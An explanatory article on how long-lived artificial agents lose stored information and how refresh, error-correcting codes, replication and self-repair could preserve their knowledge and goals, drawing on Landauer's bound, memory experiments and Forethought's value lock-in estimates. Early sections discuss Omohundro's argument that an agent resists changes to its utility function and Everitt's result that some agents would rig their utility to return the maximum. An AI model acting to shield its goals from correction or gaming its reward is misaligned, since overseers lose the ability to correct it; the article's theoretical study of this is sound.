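# Information loss, memory limits and self-repair in long-lived artificial agents

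## What a long-lived agent has to keep, and how stored information is lost

A long-lived artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions based on what it has stored about the world and its goals, and continues to do so for far longer than any of its parts last. It stores this information in physical form, such as magnetised grains, trapped charge or marks in glass, all of which decay. An agent running for centuries therefore needs spare copies, repairs and new parts to keep its knowledge and goals intact. The subject draws on the physics of memory, coding theory, and the branch of AI safety research that asks whether an agent's goals stay fixed. Some of the interest in it comes from claims about very long timespans. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI able to do every task as well as a human would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values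 without loss, and to pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

### What has to last

An agent that runs a seed bank, for example, needs knowledge (which vault holds which species), a goal (keep as many species viable as possible), procedures for acting on the goal (how to test whether a seed is viable), and machinery that repairs the other three. Losing any one of these is enough to ruin the agent. For instance, a perfectly preserved record of the goal is useless if the agent has lost the procedure for applying it.

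Memory here means any physical state that carries information from an agent's past into its later choices. For an agent built on a language model, that covers the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the files the agent keeps, and the text in its context, which is the input the model uses to produce its next output.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent formally. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, and the sequence so far is its history. A policy is a function from histories to actions. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes or histories, and the agent acts to maximise it. In this model the utility function u gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and a whole future is worth u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later scores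 count for less. The utility function is stable if the agent keeps acting by the same rule. The model puts no limit on memory, since the history grows with every step and the policy takes all of it as input. A physical agent can store only a finite number of bits, so it must eventually discard some of its history.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument for goal preservation in *The basic AI drives* (2008) and summarized it in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent uses its current utility function to judge all its options, including changing that function or letting it change. A later self with a different function would work for something else, so that future scores low under the current function, and the agent prefers options that leave the function alone. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books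 until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. He allows three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function is a physical object. The function might refer to its own stored value, the agent might add a taste for retaliation to deter an enemy, or the function might take up so much storage that the agent gains by deleting parts it does not expect to use. Omohundro thought the last case unlikely, but it is the most relevant of the three to an agent with a small memory and a very long life.

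Everitt and colleagues proved that the argument that a rational agent will preserve its goals works under two conditions. The agent must foresee how a self-modification will change its later actions, and it must score the future with its current utility function. If it instead scores each future moment with whatever function it will have by then, its best move is to install a function that always returns the maximum. An agent that cannot foresee the effects of self-modification is indifferent to it, and might damage its own circuitry without seeing any loss.

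Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument outright in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They hold that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because the goal is gone by the time the failure comes. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal unless she presses a button on the first day. When she decides not to press it, she still has the goal and is choosing something that defeats it. The reply seems right for any agent that scores whole futures by its present utility function. It remains disputed whether rationality alone requires an agent to do this, but an engineer can build a particular machine to do so.

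A motive to protect memory does not guarantee that the memory survives. The theorem covers only changes that the agent chooses, so it does not apply when a stray particle flips a bit in the goal file.

### How a stored bit fails

A bit is a physical system with two stable states and an energy barrier between them, like a ball that can rest in either of two valleys. Heat keeps the ball jittering. Once in a long while a jitter is large enough to carry it over the ridge, and a 1 becomes a 0. De Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, use the standard formula for this, the Arrhenius law:

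P = 1 − exp(−t/τ), with τ = (1/f₀) exp(ΔE/kT)

P is the bit's error rate, the probability that it has switched by accident after time t. ΔE is the height of the barrier, T is the absolute temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The attempt frequency f₀ is how often the jitter pushes the bit against the barrier, about a billion times a second for magnetic particles.

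De Vries and colleagues wanted a disk that could outlast the human race. Allowing one wrong bit in 100,000, which ordinary codes can correct, they found that storing data for a million years requires an energy barrier of 63 kT, and a billion years requires 70 kT. Lifetime grows exponentially with the barrier's height, so a barrier one-ninth higher makes the data last a thousand times longer. *Ultralong-term high-density data storage with atomic defects in SiC* (2023) describes a trade-off between how long a bit lasts and how much energy it takes to write. An agent can store its founding goals almost permanently, but it rewrites its working memory too often to store it the same way.

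The formula ignores bits that flip back, so it holds only while P is small. Over much longer times the two states become equally likely, regardless of the initial state. Chiuchiù, López-Suárez and colleagues (2017), in *Cost of remembering a bit of information*, consider the memory statistically lost at that point.

Engineers estimate such lifetimes by heating samples and extrapolating. De Vries and colleagues kept tungsten lines sealed in silicon nitride at 473 kelvin (200 °C) for about an hour and saw no damage. Their model requires a lower temperature than that to support a lifetime of a million years. Microsoft's researchers baked laser-written glass at 440 to 500 °C and projected a life of more than 10,000 years at room temperature, according to Tom's Hardware. These tests provide good evidence about damage from heat but very little about other kinds of damage. In a second set of tungsten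 samples, which carried QR codes, the covering layer cracked in the oven and the software could no longer read some of the codes, although the tungsten underneath still held the information.

Radiation can flip a bit at once without doing the memory cell lasting harm. This happens when a charged particle, from space or from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging, leaves enough charge in the cell. Such a particle may carry millions of electronvolts, far more than the 1.8-electronvolt barrier that would hold a bit for a billion years at room temperature.

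Storage hardware also wears out. Bearings seize in disk drives, and the insulation in flash memory degrades a little each time a cell is rewritten. Magnetic tapes and hard disks degrade after a few years or decades, according to Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026). When a drive fails, all its bits are lost together. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event damages many copies at once. It matters because most calculations of how long data will last assume that errors occur independently. Forethought's example is a meteor that hits a computer and destroys the data however it was arranged inside the machine.

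### Entropy and the price of correction

Entropy has two meanings in this field. The first is uncertainty about a state. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy is H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), a quantity Claude Shannon introduced into communication theory. A memory cell that certainly holds a 1 has zero entropy, and one that is equally likely to hold a 1 or a 0 has the maximum of one bit, so a cell's entropy rises from zero to one bit as it decays. The second meaning is thermodynamic entropy, which rises by Q/T in surroundings at temperature T when heat Q flows into them. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. One bit of uncertainty about a physical memory corresponds to k ln 2 of thermodynamic entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

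In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before. This removes one bit of uncertainty from the memory, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which they gain as heat. The minimum heat, called Landauer's bound, is therefore kT ln 2 per erased bit, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested the bound on a one-bit memory made from a single microscopic particle in a trap with two wells. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat levelled off at the bound. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports agreement within two standard deviations for tiny magnets, which are closer to a usable device.

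At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature. Real computers dissipate many orders of magnitude more energy per operation (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*), so the limit does not constrain any present machine. It starts to matter for an agent that has to run indefinitely on a fixed amount of energy.

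People sometimes conclude from the second law that no memory can last. The law rules out only lasting order in an isolated system, and an agent need not be isolated. It can take in free energy (energy that is available to do work) and push entropy out, much as a refrigerator stays cold by warming the kitchen. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe a model, due to the physicist Vlatko Vedral, that makes the comparison exact:

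1. A box holds a single gas molecule. Left means 0, right means 1, and the correct value is 0.
2. An error lets the molecule wander, so its position is now uncertain.
3. A molecule in a second box, which started in a known position, comes to match the first. This is the measurement.
4. A mechanism reads the second box and moves the first molecule back to the left. The data are correct again, and the uncertainty now sits in the second box.
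5. Before the second box can serve again, something must compress its molecule back to the starting side. That takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which leaves as heat.

Error correction moves uncertainty from the data into a helper system, and from there into the surroundings. The second law requires this process to use energy for as long as it runs, but sets no limit on how long it can run.

*Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (Taati, 2021) studies grids of cells whose updating rule can run backwards and so never discards information. The entropy that noise adds to such a grid therefore builds up, and the grid loses all trace of its starting state exponentially fast. A reliable memory apparently has to be able to discard information.

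### Refresh, error correction, self-repair and replacement

Refresh means reading a stored value and writing it back before it decays, without comparing it with other copies. A laptop's main memory depends on refresh because each cell holds a small charge that leaks away, and a circuit restores it many times a second. Refresh doesn't correct errors, so if a cell has already flipped to the wrong value, the next refresh writes that value back at full strength. Chiuchiù and colleagues calculate that even an ideal refresh routine eventually fails.

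Undoing an error requires redundancy, which means storing more symbols than the information needs so that damage can be detected or undone. An error-correcting code turns a message of n symbols into a longer codeword of m symbols, from which a decoder can compute the original after a limited number of errors. The ratio n/m is the code's rate, the share of storage used for the message rather than for redundancy. The simplest such code repeats the whole message and takes a majority vote, but others need fewer extra symbols. QR codes use error correction, so one on a scuffed ticket can still scan. Even at the setting that fits the most data, a QR code can lose up to 7% of that data and stay readable.

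The phone that scans the damaged ticket is itself undamaged. A long-lived agent with nobody to service it can't count on an intact repairer, because its repair program is stored in the same kind of memory as everything else. Self-repair means detecting and undoing damage using parts of the system that are exposed to the same damage. Skin, for example, closes a cut using cells that the next cut can kill. Self-repair is hardest when the damage affects the repair mechanism first.

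Replacement means copying information from a failing part to a new one and discarding the old part, as people do when they move their photographs to a new phone. Archives built on today's media have to do this every few years, which uses considerable energy. Forethought proposes the same remedy for AI systems on a larger scale, with copies kept in many distant places and a new copy replacing any that fails. Replacement is the most powerful of the four methods, but it depends on a supply of new parts.

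### Three questions to ask of any lasting memory

Whether stored bits survive depends on how often errors occur, how many copies exist, how quickly repair follows damage, and whether one event can damage all the copies.

To check whether a memory has survived intact, the agent has to compare it with a reference, but the reference and the program that does the comparing are also stored in memory. Forethought expects large failures to be noticed, because somebody will see a wrecked machine or the system will malfunction at once. A small change in a part of memory that the agent rarely uses is harder to detect, and might go unnoticed for centuries before it affects a decision.

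Error correction guarantees that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but Forethought warns that it does not protect an agent's goals against changes that arise from correct processing. An agent that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning can shift the concepts in which its goals are worded. The seed-bank agent, for example, might preserve every bit of the instruction to keep species viable, but learn over the centuries to build a plant from a digital record of its genome and decide that it no longer needs the seeds.

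## Keeping one bit: an experiment on a mechanical memory

The smallest memory an agent could have is a single bit with no copy to check it against. Landauer's bound gives the minimum heat released by erasing such a bit, but it doesn't cover keeping one. Chiuchiù and colleagues, mainly at the University of Perugia, asked how little energy it takes to keep one bit readable for a given time, and whether refreshing it can preserve it forever.

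### A particle in two valleys

The model is an exact version of the ball in two valleys, with a particle on a line and the ridge at x = 0. A particle on the right (x > 0) means 1, and a particle on the left means 0. The landscape is U(x) = 4(−x²/2 + x⁴/4), with valley floors at −1 and +1. Because the jitter is random, the model uses a probability distribution p(x, t), the chance of finding the particle near each position x at time t.

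Suppose someone writes a 1. The distribution starts as a narrow peak on the floor of the right-hand valley, then spreads in two stages. First the peak widens until it fills the valley. Then, much more slowly, probability leaks over the ridge and a second peak grows on the left. In the numerical example, the second stage takes about 53,000 times as long as the first. The total probability on the left at time t, P₀(t), is the chance that the memory holds the wrong value. When P₀ reaches one half, a reading is as likely to be wrong as right.

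A refresh squeezes the distribution back into a narrow peak before much of it has crossed the ridge. It doesn't move particles between the valleys, so a particle that has already crossed stays in the wrong one.

### The chance of losing the bit

If refreshes come at intervals of t_R, a total time t contains t/t_R of them. The bit survives one interval with probability 1 − P₀(t_R), and it has to survive every interval. The chance of losing it at some point is therefore

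P_E = 1 − [1 − P₀(t_R)]^(t/t_R)

When the chance of loss is small, it is roughly P₀ multiplied by the number of refreshes. A bit with a one-in-a-billion chance of crossing per interval has about a one-in-a-million chance of loss after a thousand refreshes.

A designer would first choose the storage time t and the tolerable risk P_E, then work out how often to refresh the memory. Longer storage or a lower risk requires shorter intervals between refreshes. Each combination of t and P_E also has a maximum interval, beyond which squeezing cannot keep the risk low enough because even a perfectly sharp peak spreads too far before the next refresh.

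### The cantilever experiment

Squeezing a distribution lowers its entropy, so it must release heat. If σ_f is the width of the peak just before a refresh and σ_i the width just after, the minimum heat is

Q = kT ln(σ_f/σ_i)

Squeezing a peak to half its width costs kT ln 2, the same as erasing a bit.

To test this formula, Chiuchiù and colleagues used a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end. It was 200 micrometres long, with a magnet glued to its tip. An electromagnet faced the tip, and a laser reflected off the cantilever recorded its position. The cantilever sat in a vacuum at room temperature, where heat alone made it vibrate.

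With 0.5 volts on the electromagnet, magnetic repulsion partly cancelled the cantilever's stiffness, and the tip wandered over a wider range. To refresh the memory, the experimenters lowered the voltage steadily to zero, which stiffened the cantilever and narrowed the range. They then abruptly restored the voltage and let the range widen again. They recorded about 500 trajectories at each refresh speed and calculated the average work from the measured positions.

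Fast refreshes released more heat than the theoretical minimum, mainly because of friction inside the cantilever. As the refreshes slowed, the heat fell towards that minimum for several different amounts of squeezing. This is good evidence for the minimum heat a single refresh releases. However, the cantilever had only one valley, so it never stored a 0 or a 1 that could fail, and the results about lifetime come from the model.

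### Whether remembering can cost almost nothing

Multiplying the cost of one refresh by the number of refreshes gives the minimum for the whole storage time:

Q_m = (t/t_R) kT ln(σ_f/σ_i)

In the model, refreshing more often lowers the total energy needed. It adds terms to the sum, but each term is smaller because the particle has less time to approach the ridge, so each refresh can squeeze the peak very little and leave it close to its natural width. Chiuchiù and colleagues concluded that the energy needed to keep a bit for a fixed time, at a fixed risk, can in principle be made as small as one likes.

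This limit is not usable in practice. A memory under constant refresh can never be read, and a refresh uses little energy only when it is slow, so the interval between refreshes can't shrink to zero. Performing each refresh at a finite speed raises the energy needed by orders of magnitude.

Theory also gives reason for caution. *The thermodynamic budget of objectivity* (2026) derives a minimum rate of upkeep for records in materials that drift back to thermal equilibrium. That rate is above zero for any record more reliable than chance, and it grows without limit, though only logarithmically, as the permitted error goes to zero. Part of the disagreement comes from the models, since this bound treats a record as having just two states, with no positions in between where a particle could be pushed back before it crosses. But the formula for Q_m also includes only the width of each peak and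 omits the work of pushing back the rare particle that has climbed most of the way up the barrier. That work is tiny when the barrier is high, but it isn't zero. The work needed to maintain a record can probably be made as small as one likes only if the designer is also free to raise the barrier.

### Why refreshing alone must fail

The second conclusion concerns lifetime. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that the more precisely a particle's position is fixed, the less precisely its momentum can be. For a particle of mass m whose momentum has the spread normal at temperature T, the peak cannot be narrower than

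σ_min = ħ / (2√(mkT))

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Because the peak always has some width, Chiuchiù and colleagues argue, P₀ can never be exactly zero. A small risk repeated often enough becomes a near certainty, so any refresh strategy eventually loses the bit.

For a micromechanical memory with valleys one nanometre apart and a refresh every 6.6 milliseconds, the calculated lifetime of the bit is at most about 2 years if the user tolerates a one-in-a-million risk of loss (P_E = 10⁻⁶). At a risk of one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴), the lifetime is about 200 years.

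The device is the same in both cases. Two years contain nearly ten billion refreshes, and putting either pair of figures into the formula gives a P₀ of about 10⁻¹⁶ per refresh. The longer life is a hundred times the shorter one only because the accepted risk is a hundred times higher. By the same formula, a user willing to accept even odds could wait about 1.4 million years.

The uncertainty principle seems to matter less to these figures than the argument suggests. The narrowest possible peak in this device is 9.6 × 10⁻²⁰ metres wide, about ten billion times smaller than the gap between the valleys. A peak that narrow has practically no probability on the wrong side, so nearly all of the risk must come from heat spreading it during the 6.6 milliseconds before the next refresh. Even with a classical particle starting from an exact position, the bit would eventually be lost. Refreshing more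 often would make the bit last longer, well before quantum mechanics limited the gain. The figures are also rough, since 10⁻¹⁶ is about the smallest difference from 1 that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent.

Two years is not a general limit for single bits, either. With a barrier as high as de Vries and colleagues proposed, a bit needs no refresh for a million years. The only part of the second conclusion that still holds is that refresh cannot reduce the risk to zero, so a lone bit has a finite expected life.

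That conclusion doesn't apply to a memory with redundancy, because refresh doesn't compare copies. With three copies and a majority vote, a single crossing would not destroy the information.

### The energy cost of real memory cells

The main memory in most computers is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), in which a capacitor holds charge behind a transistor that acts as a switch. The charge leaks, always drifting towards a level that the outside voltage sets. Because the cell has only this one valley, a particle in two valleys is a poor picture of it.

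In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) measured the heat that erasing such a cell releases. Working at the Japanese company NTT, they built a silicon DRAM cell with a sensor that could count single electrons, and put it through 1,998 erasure cycles in one typical run. The heat stayed above Landauer's bound however slowly they erased the cell, and the excess grew as they required fewer errors. Slow erasure had brought the cantilever close to the bound because its peak could stay in equilibrium throughout. A DRAM cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 is out of equilibrium from the start, and when erasure begins the charge rushes towards the middle and releases heat.

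According to Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure*, a cell small or cold enough to hold only about one electron would avoid this penalty. The NTT device would have to run below roughly 25 kelvin. Such a cell would also give a much weaker signal when read, so reading errors or a more demanding amplifier might offset the energy saved on erasing.

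Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, simulated DRAM alongside SRAM (static random-access memory), the faster kind found inside processors. An SRAM cell consists of two NOT gates wired in a loop, so that each gate's output holds the other in place. This gives it two stable states, like the two valleys, but only while a voltage drives current through the gates. They searched by computer for the control voltages that would erase a bit with the least heat and the fewest errors:

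| | DRAM | SRAM |
|---|---|---|
| What holds the bit | Charge on a capacitor | Two gates under constant voltage |
| Cheapest way to erase | As slowly as possible | At an intermediate speed |
| Why | Slow changes keep the charge close to equilibrium | Heat from holding the state builds up with time |

Erasing a bit took far more energy than Landauer's bound in both kinds of cell, largely because it means discharging a capacitor. In the smallest DRAM case they simulated, the slow limit is about 22 kT, roughly thirty times the bound. Chen and Limmer left out the energy of refreshing DRAM, so their DRAM results cover erasing a bit but not keeping one. For SRAM they did include the energy used to keep a bit, which they call housekeeping heat. The cell releases this heat for as long as it holds a bit, whether or not anyone uses the bit.

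That power does improve reliability. In *Stochastic thermodynamic bounds on logical circuit operation*, Helms, Chen and Limmer (2022) calculated that raising an SRAM cell's driving voltage from 2 to 5 times the thermal voltage (about 26 millivolts at room temperature) lengthens the average time before a spontaneous flip from about 100 nanoseconds to 20 milliseconds.

In *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) compared raising the voltage with wiring up to seven such units into a chain that acts as one bit. Heat output rises in proportion to both voltage and chain length. The logarithm of the lifetime grows with the square of the voltage but less than proportionally with length, so for the same heat, a short chain at high voltage lasts longest. They argue that lengthening the chain helps less because a flip starts in one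 place and then spreads easily along the chain. Extra hardware adds much less protection when each part follows its neighbours than when the parts fail independently.

Ordinary chips run at thirty or more times the thermal voltage, where flips caused by heat alone are too rare to simulate directly. Holding a bit this stably takes a lot of energy, which Bergach (2026) calls "rent" in *The Price of Remembering*. For an SRAM bit held for nanoseconds, this energy is a hundred to a thousand times Landauer's bound, and for a DRAM bit held until its next refresh, it is one to ten million times the bound. In a simulated processor whose stored data circulate in rings, the clock signal that keeps the circuits in step used four-fifths of this energy.

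A machine can avoid using energy to keep a value in memory by fetching it again from slower storage or recomputing it. Flash and disks use almost no power to hold data, though they are slow and take much more energy to write. An agent that had to save energy would therefore keep its founding goals and rarely used knowledge on flash or disk, and use energy to hold only what it was currently thinking about.

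Some designers already choose refresh and redundancy together. *Reducing Power Consumption of Embedded Dynamic Memories with ECCs* (2026) adds up the power needed to refresh, read and write a memory and to run an error-correcting code, then selects the code and refresh interval with the lowest total. A stronger code can repair more failed cells, so the memory can go longer between refreshes, but the repair circuits also use power.

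## Storing a petabyte without error for a billion years

A bit that is only refreshed will eventually be lost. Copies that correct one another last far longer, and Forethought's claim that AI could preserve values for millions of years depends on such copies. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, later estimated that keeping a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits) free of errors for a billion years would take 25 times the storage.

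### What the agent would store

Writing is a poor way to record values in detail. As Forethought points out, nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise, because they didn't write down enough of their views. The proposed remedy is to store a whole mind, which could be a software emulation of a particular person's brain or an AI that has spent a long time asking an institution's founders how they would want hard cases decided. Later generations could then start the mind up and consult it.

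The proposal works only if the stored values are discrete. A circuit can restore a slightly weakened 1 to a full 1, but a continuous value has no set level to be restored to, so small errors build up. Forethought considers this little difficulty because almost all AI systems already use discrete numbers.

In Forethought's online discussion of the report, a reader posting as trammell objected that with any fixed amount of redundancy, an error becomes likely over a long enough period. He asked how much storage a petabyte of data would need to keep the risk of error below 1% for a billion years.

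For storage over a billion years, Finnveden assumed hardware in regular use, with a civilisation to supply electricity and replace worn-out drives. Finnveden did not consider a hard drive left untouched for all that time, since no code helps once the whole drive has lost its magnetism. Untouched media can last for decades. *A tape I cannot read* describes how a copy of an early Unix operating system was recovered from a 1970s tape in December 2025, though only with specialised equipment.

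### Five copies and a daily vote

His scheme has three rules:

1. The computer stores each bit as N copies.
2. Whenever it uses the bit, it takes the majority value of the N copies.
3. Once a day, it resets all N copies to the majority value.

The third rule prevents damage from accumulating. A single wrong copy is outvoted and corrected within a day, so the bit is lost only if most of its copies flip between resets.

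Finnveden assumed that each copy has a probability p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on a given day. The figure comes from IBM studies in the 1990s, which the Stack Overflow thread *cosmic rays what is the probability they will affect a program* cites for a rate of about one cosmic-ray error per 256 megabytes of working memory per month. Working memory is probably less stable than long-term storage, and measurements on real machines give very different rates. A billion years is about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days.

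With one copy, the chance that a bit never flips in a billion years is about exp(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹) = exp(−5.5), or 0.4%. A bit would flip five or six times on average, which makes it about as likely to end up wrong as right, so the petabyte would hold almost no information.

With three copies, a bit is lost if two of them flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is 3p², or about 7 × 10⁻²². Over a billion years, each bit has about a 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of being lost. A petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so about two million of them would still be wrong.

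With five copies of each bit, an error requires three to flip on the same day. There are ten possible sets of three, so the daily chance of an error in any given bit is 10p³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻³². Multiplying by the number of days and the number of bits gives about 0.0001 expected errors in the entire petabyte, so there is a 99.99% chance that all of it survives.

| Copies of each bit | Flips in one day that lose it | Result after a billion years |
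|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4% chance that a given bit has never flipped |
| 3 | 2 | About 2 million wrong bits in the petabyte |
| 5 | 3 | 99.99% chance of no wrong bits |
| 7 | 4 | About 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ expected wrong bits |

The last row extends Finnveden's method by one step. Each extra pair of copies multiplies the expected number of errors by p times a small constant, which here cuts it by a factor of at least ten billion. This answers trammell's objection, because although any fixed number of copies eventually fails, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the storage time.

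By the same formula, five copies keep the risk below 1% as long as the true flip rate is less than about five times Finnveden's assumed figure, while seven copies would tolerate a rate a thousand times that figure. Five copies would also meet the 1% target with a vote every ten days instead of every day. Finnveden chose a daily vote as a compromise, because very frequent resets could interfere with normal use of the computer, and errors in resetting might outnumber those from cosmic rays.

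### Five sites

Voting among copies in one building does not protect the data from an earthquake, or from a technician who accidentally deletes a file instead of copying it. Finnveden's scheme therefore keeps a complete set of the data at each of five sites. He assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its set on any given day, or about one loss every three years, and that someone notices and replaces the set within a day.

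The probability that all five sets disappear on the same day is (0.001)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵. Over the 3.65 × 10¹¹ days in a billion years, the risk is about 0.04%, so the probability that at least one set is always available is 99.96%. With five copies of each bit at each of five sites, there are 25 copies in total.

This result depends heavily on replacing a lost set within a day. If replacement took a week, each site would have a 0.7% chance of failing within any one repair period, and the risk of losing all five over a billion years would rise from 0.04% to about 58%. An agent relying on this scheme therefore needs working replacement hardware that almost always arrives on time. Adding a sixth site would reduce the risk with week-long replacement to about 0.6%.

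### Why codes need less space than copies

Plain copying is the easiest form of redundancy to analyse and close to the most wasteful. *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (MacKay, 2003) gives the example of a disk drive that gets one bit in ten wrong. Building one drive with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ takes about sixty of these drives if the data is simply copied, but a good enough code could do it with two.

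The (7,4) Hamming code shows where the saving comes from. It protects four data bits with three check bits. The first check bit makes the number of 1s even among itself and data bits 1, 2 and 3. The second does the same for data bits 2, 3 and 4, and the third for data bits 1, 3 and 4. If only data bit 2 flips, the first two checks fail and the third holds. Each of the seven possible single flips produces a different pattern, so the decoder can identify which bit to flip back. Storing three copies of each data bit also corrects one flip per group of three, but it takes eight extra bits instead of three. If two bits flip in the same Hamming block, the decoder wrongly changes a third.

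Longer codes share their check bits among more data. Before 1948, most people believed that driving the error rate towards zero meant driving the code's rate towards zero as well. Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem proved them wrong. Every noisy channel or memory has a capacity, and for any rate below it there are codes that make the chance of error as small as one likes. The price of a smaller chance of error is a longer block, which makes decoding harder, but the share of storage given over to redundancy can stay the same. If each bit flips with probability f, the capacity is

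C = 1 − H(f), where H(f) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f))

H(f) is the entropy of a single flip-or-no-flip event. For the terrible drive, f = 0.1 and C is about 0.53, so two drives are enough. The theorem proves that such codes exist without showing how to construct them, but according to Forethought, the best modern codes come close to the limit.

For Finnveden's memory, f = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per day, which makes H(f) about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. In principle, then, a petabyte needs little more than half a megabyte of check bits to recover from one day's flips. Decoding a petabyte as a single block is impractical, but an ordinary code gets most of the benefit. One of the BCH codes, a family that generalises Hamming's, adds 30 check bits to 993 data bits and corrects any three flips among them. With daily correction, it would leave a risk of roughly one in a hundred million of an uncorrected error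 over the billion years. This is far safer than keeping five copies, and it takes 3% extra storage instead of 400%.

Codes can also work across sites. Suppose ten sites each hold a fifth of a petabyte, coded so that any five can reconstruct the whole. The data are lost only if at least six sites fail on the same day, and at Finnveden's failure rate the risk of that over a billion years is below 0.01%. Combining the two codes reduces the total storage from 25 petabytes to a little over two. Finnveden's multiple of 25 is therefore best understood as the storage an easy method needs, and the real requirement is much lower.

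### Protecting the computation as well

A stored mind is useful only if a computer can run it correctly. In a long computation each result feeds into the next, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it. The voting circuits can also fail. Gács (1986) connects this problem to memory, because information held anywhere during a computation decays and the machine has to maintain it actively while it works.

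The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a series of lectures at the California Institute of Technology. In his model, every component has a fixed chance of giving the wrong output, including the components that correct errors. His solution carries each value on a bundle of wires instead of a single wire. Many gates perform each step in parallel, then a layer of voting gates reduces the errors in the bundle. Each voting gate takes three wires and outputs their majority value.

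If a share x of the wires is wrong, the majority of three wires picked at random is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. With perfect voting gates, a bundle with 1% of its wires wrong would come out with 0.03% wrong. If each gate also errs one time in a thousand, the share settles at about 0.1%, however many steps follow. The majority of a large bundle is therefore almost always right, even though any single wire may be wrong. The method fails when three-way voting gates err more than one time in six, because they then add errors faster than they remove them, and the bundle drifts towards half right and half wrong.

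The hardware overhead is modest because the chance of error falls exponentially as hardware is added. A computation with w operations needs only about log w times as much hardware per operation, or w log w in total, so going from a billion operations to a billion billion only doubles the hardware needed per operation. Forethought notes that later schemes do better.

Finnveden judged that errors in the voting would be negligible compared with cosmic-ray flips if the design keeps them from becoming correlated. He acknowledged that this might require slightly more than five copies.

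### Whether an agent could afford the redundancy

Trammell's second objection was that redundancy could put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. An agent that stores everything 25 times over uses 96% of its capacity for the extra copies. Rivals with other values could use that share of their own capacity productively and outgrow it. Even an agent with no rivals might prefer ten times the storage now to a small reduction in the risk that its values will change later.

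Finnveden replied that the burden depends on how much data an agent protects this way. Storing 25 copies of every bit it ever produced would be a serious handicap, but protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take few resources. He also questioned whether tolerating errors is an advantage. Cancer doesn't make an animal fitter, and random errors might split an institution into quarrelling factions that a united enemy could easily defeat.

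Finnveden expected an agent without rivals to be so rich that most kinds of values would give it reason to spend resources on safety. An agent satisfied by a modest amount of wealth would have plenty left to spend on avoiding disasters. An agent that always wants more would still have most of its future resources to collect from space, so it would lose a great deal, by its current values, if those values changed before then. He thought the exceptions would be agents that care less about the distant future or don't much mind the changes most likely to occur.

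The reply about crucial files seems convincing for storage, especially since error-correcting codes need so little extra space. It is less complete for an agent that acts, which must also protect the programs that read those files and the working memory that holds a half-finished decision. Protecting these as well takes more resources, though still far fewer than protecting everything. The calculation also covers only changes to the bits, so it doesn't address goals that change while every bit stays the same.

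### The energy needed to correct the errors

Forethought's discussion gives no energy figure, but Landauer's bound supplies a minimum. The following calculation is separate from Finnveden's.

Five copies of a petabyte make 4 × 10¹⁶ stored bits, of which about 600,000 flip each day. Correcting them leaves a record of which bits flipped, and the machine has to erase that record. Identifying each flipped bit takes about 37 bits of information, so the daily record is about 22 million bits, which matches H(f) times the number of stored bits. Erasing it at room temperature releases at least 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. With all five sites, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules a day.

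Over the billion years, this totals about a tenth of a joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple ten centimetres. The physical minimum energy is therefore no obstacle to storage on this scale.

Real machines use far more energy because they read every bit to find the few that have changed. *Keeping Bits Safe* estimates that checking a petabyte once a month requires the bandwidth of three gigabit network connections running constantly at full speed. Reading five petabytes every day would take about 150 times that bandwidth at each site. The article also warns that extra reading can raise the risk of failure, and that spending more on reliability makes an archive more likely to run out of money.

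### Failures that damage every copy at once

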